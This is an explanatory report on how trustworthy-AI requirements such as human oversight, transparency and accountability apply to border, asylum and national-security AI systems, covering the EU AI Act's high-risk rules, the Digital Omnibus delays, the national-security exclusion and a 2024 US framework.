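# Applying Trustworthy-AI Requirements Such as Human Oversight to Border and Security Systems

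## What trustworthy-AI rules require and where border and security agencies use AI

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and technically sound. Governments and expert bodies have written many rules for it, mostly with companies in mind, such as a firm that sells software for sorting job applications or a bank that scores loans. Border police, immigration ministries and security agencies also use AI to match faces to passports, pick out travellers for questioning, sort asylum files and scan cargo. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether requirements such as human oversight, transparency and accountability are still effective when the user of the AI can refuse someone entry to a country or lock them up.

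### The seven requirements

The best-known list of requirements comes from a panel of experts whom the European Commission appointed. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) drew more than 500 comments as a draft and appeared in final form in April 2019. They are not law, though the EU AI Act of 2024 turned much of their content into binding duties. There are seven requirements:

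- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected and of good quality, and only those with a legitimate reason can reach them.
- Transparency: others can trace what the system did, the people concerned get an explanation that suits them, and nobody deals with an AI system unawares.
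- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, works for people with disabilities and gives those it affects a part in its design.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the benefits extend to future generations, and the system is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

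Suppose a passenger's name and birth date resemble those of a wanted man, and an airport screening system produces a hit, meaning a match between a traveller's data and a database entry, a watchlist or a risk rule. The passenger is a false positive, a person the system flagged wrongly. Here, oversight means that an officer can examine the match, see that it is wrong and let him through. Transparency means that the officer knows how often such hits are wrong, the passenger can find out why he was stopped, and an auditor can consult a record of the stop. Accountability means that an identifiable body must explain the stop, correct the data so that he is not stopped on every trip, and face a consequence if it fails to. If no such body exists, there is an accountability gap.

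False positives are common in border and security screening because so few travellers are wanted. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system screens a million travellers, ten of whom are wanted, and that it finds all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent travellers. Officers then face about 1,010 hits, and about 99 per cent of them are wrong despite the system's low error rate.

### Where the human stands

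Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The guidelines name three approaches. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, like an officer who confirms every watchlist match. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can intervene, like an officer watching a row of automatic passport gates. A human in command decides whether the agency uses the system and for what purposes.

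*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone studies results in bulk and redesigns or retrains the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the rules. An agency can have the first and lack the others, which is a problem because an officer at a desk sees one traveller at a time. She cannot notice that the system flags one nationality twice as often as another with no better results, but someone with a month of data can.

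Data protection law also has a separate category for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the EU's data protection rules, explains that "solely" means no meaningful human intervention took place, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee clicks "confirm" without looking. Immigration authorities publicly invoke this distinction. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, Australian officials have said that a human makes the final determination even where AI informs it, and British officials have testified that their immigration risk profiling involves no solely automated decisions.

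Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can undermine such assurances. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy law within the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mostly describes how oversight fails. In one experiment it cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even for experienced radiologists. It also describes HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation treat the tool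 as if it were deciding by itself.

### What an overseer needs

What would make the human more than a signature? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change the outcome. A stop button that does not work fails this test, and so does an office where nobody considers the overseer's objections.
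- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander rules this out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk.

The first three together are the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

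The EDPS describes several cases in which public offices failed to meet these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance, and some local managers forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management targets rewarded volume.

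Better explanations do not reliably fix the knowledge problem either. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

Intentions may be the hardest condition for a border force to meet. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with either a fair or a biased recommendation system. They were no more likely to follow the fair system, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A border force's interest is in catching people. If the finding also applies to border officers, which would need to be tested, reviewers will tend to err in the same direction as the system they review.

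Whether the person responsible has real power also matters for deciding who is to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Their view would be correct on Sterz and colleagues' account. An agency that gives its officers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. When something goes wrong, the agency can name a responsible officer, but that officer could not have acted otherwise.

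The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these requirements into items an auditor could check. Under the checklist, overseers have the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal, and their workload per shift is capped. Two people independently check high-stakes decisions. Managers log and analyse every override, test how staff decide without the system, and plant errors to see who notices them. Affected people have a usable way to appeal.

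In the checklist, the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is badly designed and should not go into use. This is hard to reconcile with border screening. In the invented watchlist example above, an officer has to clear 99 of every 100 hits. An agency would answer that its system only selects people for a check, and that clearing them is part of how it is meant to work. That answer holds only if the check is quick and harmless and the officer actually reviews each hit.

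### Four kinds of system

The European Parliament's 2021 study *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* groups the technology into biometric identification, emotion detection, risk assessment and migration monitoring. Sorting systems by how their output affects a person is more useful for questions of oversight, and gives four slightly different groups.

Identity matching checks whether someone is who they claim to be. *How the EU can overcome barriers to using Artificial Intelligence* (Slapakova, 2021) lists automated border control gates as one use of AI. These gates compare a traveller's live face with their passport photograph. If a gate wrongly refuses someone, an officer can compare the face with the passport and correct the error in a minute. But a wrong acceptance may trigger no alarm and leave the officer nothing to review.

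Risk scoring of persons estimates what somebody might do. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a computerised assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people who are waiting for an immigration hearing. An officer can't check this score as they would check a face against a photograph, because it concerns future behaviour, and a person who is detained has no chance to prove it wrong. Emotion detection also belongs in this group because it produces a judgement about a traveller's honesty or intentions.

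AI that supports case decisions prepares a file for an official. In asylum procedures, some authorities use software that assesses an applicant's speech to help establish the country of origin. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), uses this example to show how a provider might class a tool as merely preparatory. However the tool is classed, the applicant's right to asylum is at risk if the assessment is wrong and the caseworker does not correct it.

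Detection and surveillance systems look for objects, movements or patterns. HSToday, a homeland-security news outlet, reports that a RAND Europe study for Frontex, the EU's border agency, examined object recognition for spotting suspicious vehicles or cargo. Some of these tools do not single out individuals. CRiTERIA, an EU-funded research project, designed one that analyses social media posts in bulk for general trends and risks at the border. *Transparency as the defining feature for developing risk assessment AI technology*, a legal study from the project, distinguishes this kind of strategic intelligence from operational tools aimed at individuals. It finds that the draft AI Act classed only the operational tools as high-risk, but acknowledges that unreliable data in strategic tools could still affect travellers indirectly.

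### Whether the rules transfer

Commercial AI rules assume that a provider develops the system and puts it on the market, a deployer uses it under its own authority, a market regulator checks the product, and an affected person can complain. The legal study from the CRiTERIA project traces this to the draft AI Act's basis in the treaty article for the EU's internal market, which led the draft to concentrate on economic operators and put fundamental rights second. But people at borders are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions.

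People at a passport desk cannot choose another border force the way a bank's customer can try another bank. Because the agency can use force, the harm may be done before any review begins. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that when a system identifies people for arrest and search, a human may check and release the suspect, but the arrest has already happened.

Agencies keep their methods secret because smugglers and people with forged papers study the controls and adapt. Once everyone knows which travel pattern raises a score, the people it was meant to catch will avoid it. Banks have the same problem with fraudsters, so border and security agencies differ from them only in degree. But even an agency's own supplier may lack access to data. A provider of an asylum system told FRA's interviewers that its developers could not verify whether certain information correlated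 with characteristics such as ethnicity, because they did not have the necessary data. Providers need access to such data to meet a rule that makes them responsible for removing bias.

Chatham House, writing when the AI Act was still a draft, notes that limited access to the courts, lack of money and language barriers make it hard for asylum seekers to obtain a remedy. It also doubts that human oversight is much of a control in many asylum systems, because decision-makers have little training and may face political pressure. Its most telling example is the ICE risk assessment tool. According to researchers who studied the tool under several US administrations, officials manipulated its variables and weightings to suit the immigration policy of the day, until it could in effect no longer recommend release. An elected government may set detention policy, but a tool that can give only one answer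 no longer measures risk, and the officer who reads the result cannot fix that, however diligent.

Some of the problems are not specific to border agencies. FRA's study drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts across asylum, policing, employment, education and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers in any of these fields assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, and they relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks they did identify.

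Public bodies are arguably also easier to hold to account than firms. A company owes its customers what the contract and consumer law provide, while a public authority needs a legal basis for what it does, often has to give reasons, and answers to courts that can review its decisions. FRA notes that the right to good administration in EU law includes having one's affairs handled impartially and within a reasonable time. This right binds member states whenever they implement EU law.

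Courts have applied these older duties to new technology without waiting for AI legislation. Britain's Court of Appeal ruled against police use of live facial recognition because there were no clear criteria for who went on the watchlist. Judges have also told public bodies to satisfy themselves that they have done everything reasonable to prevent unlawful bias, including bias in products they buy. A Dutch court found that the government's use of software to pick out welfare recipients for fraud investigation violated the right to privacy, even though a human investigator followed up every lead. The government would not give the court access to the system, and the court held that it could not judge whether the intrusion was proportionate without independently verifiable information.

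These cases show that the duties have force once somebody brings a claim. The welfare claimants and the people scanned by British police were in the country concerned and could find lawyers there. Legal challenges are harder for visa applicants abroad, but still possible. Campaigners went to court to make the British government disclose the algorithms it used to triage immigration applications, so that they could test them for bias. The government then withdrew the tools, but denied that they were biased. The withdrawal protected later applicants, but did not show whether the tools had treated earlier applicants fairly.

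## The EU AI Act's rules for border systems

Britain's immigration triage tools came under scrutiny because campaigners went to court. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly covers such tools. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems, which are permitted but must meet requirements on risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists high-risk uses by field, including employment (point 4) and migration, asylum and border control (point 7). Recruitment agencies and visa offices therefore follow the same rules, but border and migration authorities get several exceptions. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

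### The four high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples for each of the four uses in point 7:

- Lie detection: polygraphs and similar tools, such as software that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour in an interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview is out.
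- Risk assessment: tools that estimate whether someone who enters or wants to enter poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk. A score that guards use to send a traveller to a second, closer check is in. Forecasts of migration flows that identify nobody are out.
- Examination of applications: tools that help officials decide on asylum, visas and residence permits. Software that judges whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible is in, but a chatbot that answers common questions and books appointments is out.
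- Detection and identification: tools that detect, recognise or identify people, such as live facial recognition at a crossing point, or a surveillance tower that spots people near the border and triggers a patrol. A system that looks for people in distress at sea and alerts only rescuers is out. So is software that checks whether a passport is genuine, though the same check counts as high-risk under the third use when it forms part of deciding a visa or asylum application.

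These examples accompany draft guidelines that were open for public comment until 23 July 2026, although the Act had set the Commission a deadline of 2 February. FRA had used software that infers an asylum seeker's origin from speech to show how a provider might class a tool as merely preparatory. In the examples, the Commission resolves this doubt by counting such software as high-risk when its result feeds into the official's reasoning on eligibility.

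Other boundaries depend on how the provider describes its product. The Act classes systems by their intended purpose, and under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider specifies that purpose. Suppose cameras near a border read number plates and time each journey. If the system raises an alert that a named traveller took suspiciously long, it is high-risk. If it only flags the vehicle for a technical inspection, it falls outside the risk-assessment category, even when guards then routinely check the passengers, who would hardly notice the difference.

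The Commission does not let agencies avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into two parts that are not high-risk alone. For example, an agency might use AI to calculate overstay rates by route and season, which concerns no individual, and then feed those rates into ordinary rule-based software that flags named travellers. The Commission treats the combination as a single high-risk system.

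The Act does not count all automated decision software as AI. In *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Evelien Brouwer concludes that only machine-learning systems fall within the Act's definition. An agency that wrote all its rules by hand would therefore probably be outside the Act, and a traveller sent to a closer check by one of those rules would get none of its protection, even if the rule were crude.

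### The filter for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision, and meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment that somebody else will make. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. In data-protection law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

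In the Commission's examples, software that files documents under "identity documents" or "medical records" passes the filter. So does a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's two statements, unless it labels a difference as a credibility concern. A tool that extracts all the location data from a phone, without prioritising any of it, could count as preparatory, but one that uses phone data to test whether the applicant told the truth about their route is high-risk.

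The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning, register the system and hand over the documentation if the authorities ask. In the Verfassungsblog essay *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders*, Niovi Vavoula (2024) objects that this leaves too much to providers. The European Parliament had proposed that a provider who wanted to opt out of the high-risk class notify the authority and give reasons, but the final Act does not include this requirement. Vavoula expects that most AI systems in migration will end up outside the high-risk class.

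That prediction looks too pessimistic for risk scores, because they profile people and, under the Commission's draft, scores, flags and rankings of individuals cannot use the filter. It is more plausible for translation, summaries and phone extraction. A summary can use the filter if it is neutral and adds nothing, but neutrality is hard to check from the summary alone. If the software leaves out one sentence about a threat from the police, the omission may matter more than a credibility score would, and a caseworker who reads only the summary will not notice it.

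### A recruiter and a visa office

Suppose a recruitment firm buys software that ranks applicants for a warehouse job by likely performance, and a visa office buys software that ranks visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, partly based on nationality. Both tools are high-risk. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, places software that screens or filters job applications under point 4, and the Commission gives overstay ranking as an example under point 7. Both tools profile people, so the filter can't exempt either one.

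The basic oversight duties are the same for border systems as for other high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", to keep the logs for at least six months, and to suspend the system if it presents a risk. These duties cover two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight well, namely power and knowledge. They barely address self-control, and they do not address whether a visa officer wants to protect applicants from wrong scores.

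Under Article 43, the provider of either tool also does its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes into use. Vavoula rightly criticises this self-assessment as a weakness in the migration rules, but the rules for recruitment, education and most other fields in Annex III share it. The case for an outside check is still stronger for the visa tool, because the warehouse applicant can try another employer. The Commission can introduce outside assessment for these fields later.

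Biometric systems follow a different procedure, and the border rules for them may even be stricter. A company that sells facial recognition to private customers may do its own assessment if it has applied official European standards in full. Otherwise, it must use an outside assessor, which it can choose. If the customer is an immigration or asylum authority, the public regulator replaces that outside assessor. This route could matter a good deal because the standards are running late.

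Unlike an ordinary private recruiter, the visa office must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. According to VDE, the German electrical engineers' association, this duty applies to public institutions and private bodies that provide public services. The Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment for this.

To check for bias, either organisation may need sensitive data such as ethnic origin. One asylum provider told FRA that it lacked the data for such a check. The Omnibus now allows deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But one condition is that nobody else can access the data, which could stop a visa office from sharing them with its supplier. The visa office would then have to run the check itself, which the Omnibus does not oblige deployers to do.

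#### Two people for a face match

Neither ranking tool has to meet the Act's strictest oversight rule, which requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14(5) applies this rule only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, although Brouwer describes it as if it covered every high-risk system. Even practitioners were unsure whether the rule had this limit, and Frontex included the question in a list about the Act that it drew up in June 2024 (Frontex, 2024).

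Under this rule, a stadium operator that uses facial recognition to find banned fans must have two people confirm each match before stewards act. A border force with the same software could use one person if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. The exemption is therefore not automatic, but the Act does not define "disproportionate", and a single broad national provision might be enough to grant it.

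#### A register that applicants cannot read

The supplier of the recruiter's tool must register it in a public EU database, where anyone, including a rejected candidate, can look it up. For the visa tool, both the supplier and the visa office must register, and the office may not use an unregistered system. But the public can't see these entries, because Article 49 puts border, migration and police systems in a secure section that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can open.

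The entries are also shorter. Vavoula notes that they omit the training data and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, reproduces the list of required information and marks in bold everything that border and police systems may leave out. Systems that the filter exempts from the high-risk class go into the same closed section, and their providers don't have to state there which of the four conditions they rely on. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often providers of border systems use the filter, which will make Vavoula's prediction hard to test.

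#### Notice and explanation

Both deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. If the system is used for law enforcement, the notice follows the EU's data-protection directive for police, which lets authorities delay or restrict information to protect an investigation. A visa office does not normally fall under that directive, but a border force searching for wanted criminals may.

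Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so an applicant refused a visa because of the score should qualify. If the score only leads to a longer interview, the visa office could argue that it made no such decision. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and governments are more likely to do this for border control than for recruitment.

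Visa applicants face a more basic problem, because the Act covers affected persons "that are located in the Union" and most applicants are outside it. The visa office is in the EU and must still carry out its own duties, including giving notice, but an applicant in Lagos may be unable to invoke Article 86.

Older law may help such an applicant more. Brouwer points to rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice emphasised that immigration authorities must tell people the basis for a decision so that they have an effective remedy. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right may have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

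#### Who supervises

A member state has less freedom in choosing who supervises border systems than in choosing who supervises the recruiter. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) quotes the relevant article, which requires the supervisor of border systems to be the data-protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. The visa office is therefore likely to have a more independent supervisor than the recruiter. However, each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined.

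Responsibility is less clear when national and EU bodies work together. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the EDPS oversees EU agencies' compliance with the Act and can fine them. Frontex often deploys equipment jointly with national forces, and in 2024 it asked whether the EDPS, the national authority or both would supervise a shared system, and how the deployers would divide responsibility for a penalty. Without clear answers, there is an accountability gap because each side can refer a complaint to the other.

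### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them a few days before that date, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the new start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by a Spanish law firm. The new dates depend on who uses a system and when it first came into use:

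| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New border, visa or asylum system | From 2 December 2027 |
| System for public authorities, on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI component of the EU's large-scale databases, on the market or in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Private firm's system, on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 | Only if its design changes significantly |

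The Act's rules for old systems are stricter for a visa office than for a recruiter. A recruiter can keep using an old ranking tool indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design, but a visa office must comply by August 2030 even if its system stays the same.

The Omnibus also makes the grace period easier to use. Eligibility depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. If a supplier sells an overstay tool to one government in November 2027, a second government could buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

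The large-scale databases hold visa, asylum, border-crossing and police records on millions of people. Article 111 gives their existing AI components until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act, a date the European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions. The Omnibus did not amend that paragraph. Vavoula finds some delay understandable, since the databases and the links between them are still under construction. She worries most about a shared statistics repository that will probably use AI. Its data are anonymous, so data-protection law does not apply, and the repository could operate until 2030 without any supervision. It will not decide anyone's case directly, but its reports may influence the risk rules used to decide cases.

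The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on registration, conformity assessment and explanation are outside those sections, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. However, they refer to high-risk systems, and the article that defines that class has been postponed. Someone who requests an explanation under Article 86 today would probably first have to argue that any systems legally count as high-risk yet.

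### What binds in the meantime

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Brouwer identifies four that could matter at borders: predicting from a profile that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. She suggests that the facial-recognition ban will not apply to police use of the large-scale databases until 2031. That reading seems inconsistent with Article 111, which grants the delay "without prejudice" to the bans.

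Most border AI falls outside these bans. The Commission considers even an overstay score based on nationality forbidden only if it amounts to general social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour over time and across different areas of life and treating them worse as a result.

Data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights are therefore the main legal limits on border systems for now. In April 2024 Greece's data-protection authority fined the Ministry of Migration and Asylum €175,000 over two systems in its camps for asylum seekers. Centaur monitors the camps with cameras and software that analyses movement, and Hyperion controls who enters and leaves, partly by fingerprint. The authority found that the ministry's data protection impact assessments were incomplete and that it had not cooperated properly with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to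 comply.

Under the Commission's draft examples, a camp system like Centaur would be high-risk if it tracked identified people and alerted staff, but not if it only detected a crowd surge or a loud disturbance. The Greek authority did not have to settle that question, because residents' images and fingerprints are personal data either way.

The fine came when the systems were already running, and it was small for a ministry. The GDPR also has no general requirement to test a system's accuracy before use or to build in a way to stop it. The AI Act requires both, but the Omnibus postponed these duties, among others.

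### Whether borders need special treatment

When the Act passed, the ProtectNotSurveil coalition of digital-rights and migrants' groups argued that its exceptions gave police and migration authorities a separate and weaker set of rules. Vavoula similarly criticises the Act's rules on the register for treating migration like law enforcement, although visa applicants need not be suspected of anything.

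The Act gives little justification for the exceptions. For the exception to the two-person rule, a recital cites only the "specificities" of these fields, and both Vavoula and Brouwer complain that nobody explains them. A reasonable defence is that a second reviewer would double the 1,010 or so checks in the invented watchlist example and lengthen the queues, and the extra check might add little when the officer has the traveller and the passport in front of her.

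That defence covers quick checks at a desk, but not cases where a wrong match can lead to detention, deportation or a refusal of protection, the consequences that Vavoula lists. In those cases the authority usually has time for a second opinion, and the extra work is small compared with the harm. Nothing in the Act prevents national lawmakers from limiting the exemption to matches that an officer can resolve on the spot.

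The usual argument for a closed register, that smugglers would study it, has some force for details such as which travel patterns raise a score. It is much weaker for the fact that a ministry uses a particular company's product to rank visa applicants, which would help a journalist or a lawyer far more than a smuggler. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why the entries are shorter, since only the Commission and the supervisors can open the closed section. The missing impact assessment summary probably does little harm to supervision, because Article 27 of the Act requires the deployer to notify the supervisor of the assessment's results. The closed register mainly affects applicants, journalists and lawyers, who can't look up the system.

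The Omnibus has also changed how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get documentation kept under the Act. They now request it through the supervisor, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. This could help a small equality body facing a reluctant ministry, as long as the supervisor acts quickly. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the ministry directly.

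The critics' case is less convincing on migration forecasts. The European Parliament wanted to class these as high-risk but failed. Vavoula regrets this, because a government that expects arrivals may use the warning to push people back. Brouwer adds that forecasts built on social media can intrude on privacy and free expression. These dangers are real, but many of the high-risk duties would do little about them. A forecast of 3,000 arrivals contains no individual decision to explain and no match to verify, and an accurate forecast could make pushbacks easier. An impact assessment before use might help, since the agency would have to state what it plans to do with the forecast. Pushing back people who seek protection can breach refugee law whether or not the government used AI to predict their arrival.

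## National-security exemptions and the rules that replace them

The AI Act covers a visa office's ranking tool, subject to exceptions, but not a tool that serves only national security. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act sets no duties for these systems, not even lighter ones, and an agency that relies on the national-security exclusion does not have to tell anyone.

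### What "exclusively" means

The exclusion depends on the AI system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity". A private contractor is therefore outside the Act when it uses AI to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence service. The intelligence service itself would arguably have to comply if it used AI to rank applicants for canteen jobs.

Many tools serve both national security and policing. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the legislators' explanation of the exclusion, places products sold for both purposes inside the Act, so their suppliers must comply. But the words "in so far" make the exclusion depend on how the product is used. An intelligence analyst's searches can be outside the Act while a border officer's searches with the same software are inside it.

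The Act does not define national security, but the EU's Court of Justice did in a 2020 ruling on data retention, *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court said national security concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. Ordinary serious crime and the general, permanent risk of disturbances belong to public security, which EU law covers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU law defines the two by nearly the same interests and threats, so the difference is how severe and immediate a threat is. By that test, a forged passport is normally a public security matter, and a known bomber expected on tonight's flight is a national security matter. A supplier can't tell at the time of sale which of the two its software will be used to detect.

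The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has a similar clause in its 2024 convention on AI. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. The convention restates that governments have other obligations under international law. Vogiatzoglou finds the clause hard to justify because the organisation's older European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. A state that violates someone's rights with an AI system is still liable under that older treaty.

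### One face-search tool, two users

Suppose a border force in an EU country buys software in 2028 that compares stills from its cameras with a database of wanted people. The tool is high-risk, so the supplier must build in logging and a way to stop it. The border force must do an impact assessment, register the tool, assign competent people to oversee it, and have two people confirm each match unless the law exempts it from that check. Data-protection law also applies to the images.

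A year later the border force gives the country's intelligence service a login, and the service searches the stills for a suspected bomber. These searches are outside the Act, so the duties it places on users don't apply. The service doesn't need an impact assessment, a trained overseer or a second person to confirm a match. The software still has its logs and stop function, because the supplier had to build them for the border force.

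Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers who serve both markets to need two versions of a product, one compliant and one not, and suggests that the cost may limit the exclusion's practical effect. This seems too hopeful, because under the recital a security body can use a product made for police or civilian purposes without bringing that use under the Act, so one compliant version is enough for both customers.

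All the border force's duties still apply to its own searches. It also needs a legal basis for sharing the stills, because sharing personal data is itself a use of it. It is less certain whether EU data-protection law still applies once the service has the images. In the 2020 ruling, the Court confined the national-security exception to what the state does without involving private companies. Vogiatzoglou reads this as also protecting data that police or other public bodies first collected. This reading is plausible, but the case was about duties on telecoms and internet companies, and a court might not extend it to a border force's cameras. The European Convention on Human Rights and national intelligence law apply either way.

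Suppose the service now finds a match and alerts the border force, which refuses a man entry. Under the recital, a system used even temporarily for a purpose outside national security comes within the Act, and whoever uses it for that purpose must ensure that it complies. The border force would then probably have to explain to the man what part the software played. But the service could reply that it searched only for security purposes and that the border force merely received a tip.

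If that reply succeeds, an officer acts on a match without seeing the photograph, the similarity score or the name of anyone who checked it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has the power to change the outcome but lacks the knowledge to do so sensibly. The man can complain to the border force, which cannot explain the match, or to the service, which the Act does not oblige to explain it. Brouwer criticises the Act for lacking a clear framework for holding the different actors to account. The border force could close much of this gap itself by giving the service access only if every alert comes with the photograph, the score and a named reviewer.

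Lending in the other direction is harder. Before the border force uses a tool that the service developed, it must make sure the tool complies with the Act, which may be impossible if the service will not release the test results.

### The American framework of October 2024

The Biden administration tried to write equivalent rules for national-security uses of AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in "national security systems", roughly those that are classified or serve intelligence and military missions. Under its text, every federal use of AI fell under either the framework or the general rules for civilian agencies. A face-search tool that moved from a border agency to an intelligence agency would therefore still have been covered, but by different rules.

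The framework banned some uses outright. Four of the bans matter for borders:

- making the final determination on someone's immigration status, asylum claim or admission to the United States
- inferring a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason"
- inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- profiling or tracking people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech.

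Other bans dealt with warfare, including one on removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. A commentator in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, welcomed the bans, particularly the one on emotion detection, but noted the caveats. The exception to the emotion-detection ban is wide enough that an agency could try to fit a border interview into it. The immigration ban is firmer but narrow. AI could still recommend refusing an asylum claim as long as an official made the final decision, and an official who approved every recommendation without reading it would arguably comply.

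Recommendations of that kind counted as high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. So did software that classifies someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their ability to enter the country. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following minimum practices for these uses. They had to compare the AI with other ways of doing the job and drop it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. They also had to test it in realistic conditions, look for differences in accuracy between demographic groups and keep monitoring it in use.

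The White House framework's oversight provisions resemble those of the AI Act. Agencies had to train operators on the specific system and the ways it tends to fail, counter automation bias, and make clear which human was accountable for each decision. They also had to protect staff who reported unsafe or prohibited uses, which gives some help to an overseer who wants to object but fears for her career. However, the core duty was only to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", and the framework did not cap workloads or require anyone to count how often operators disagreed with the system's output.

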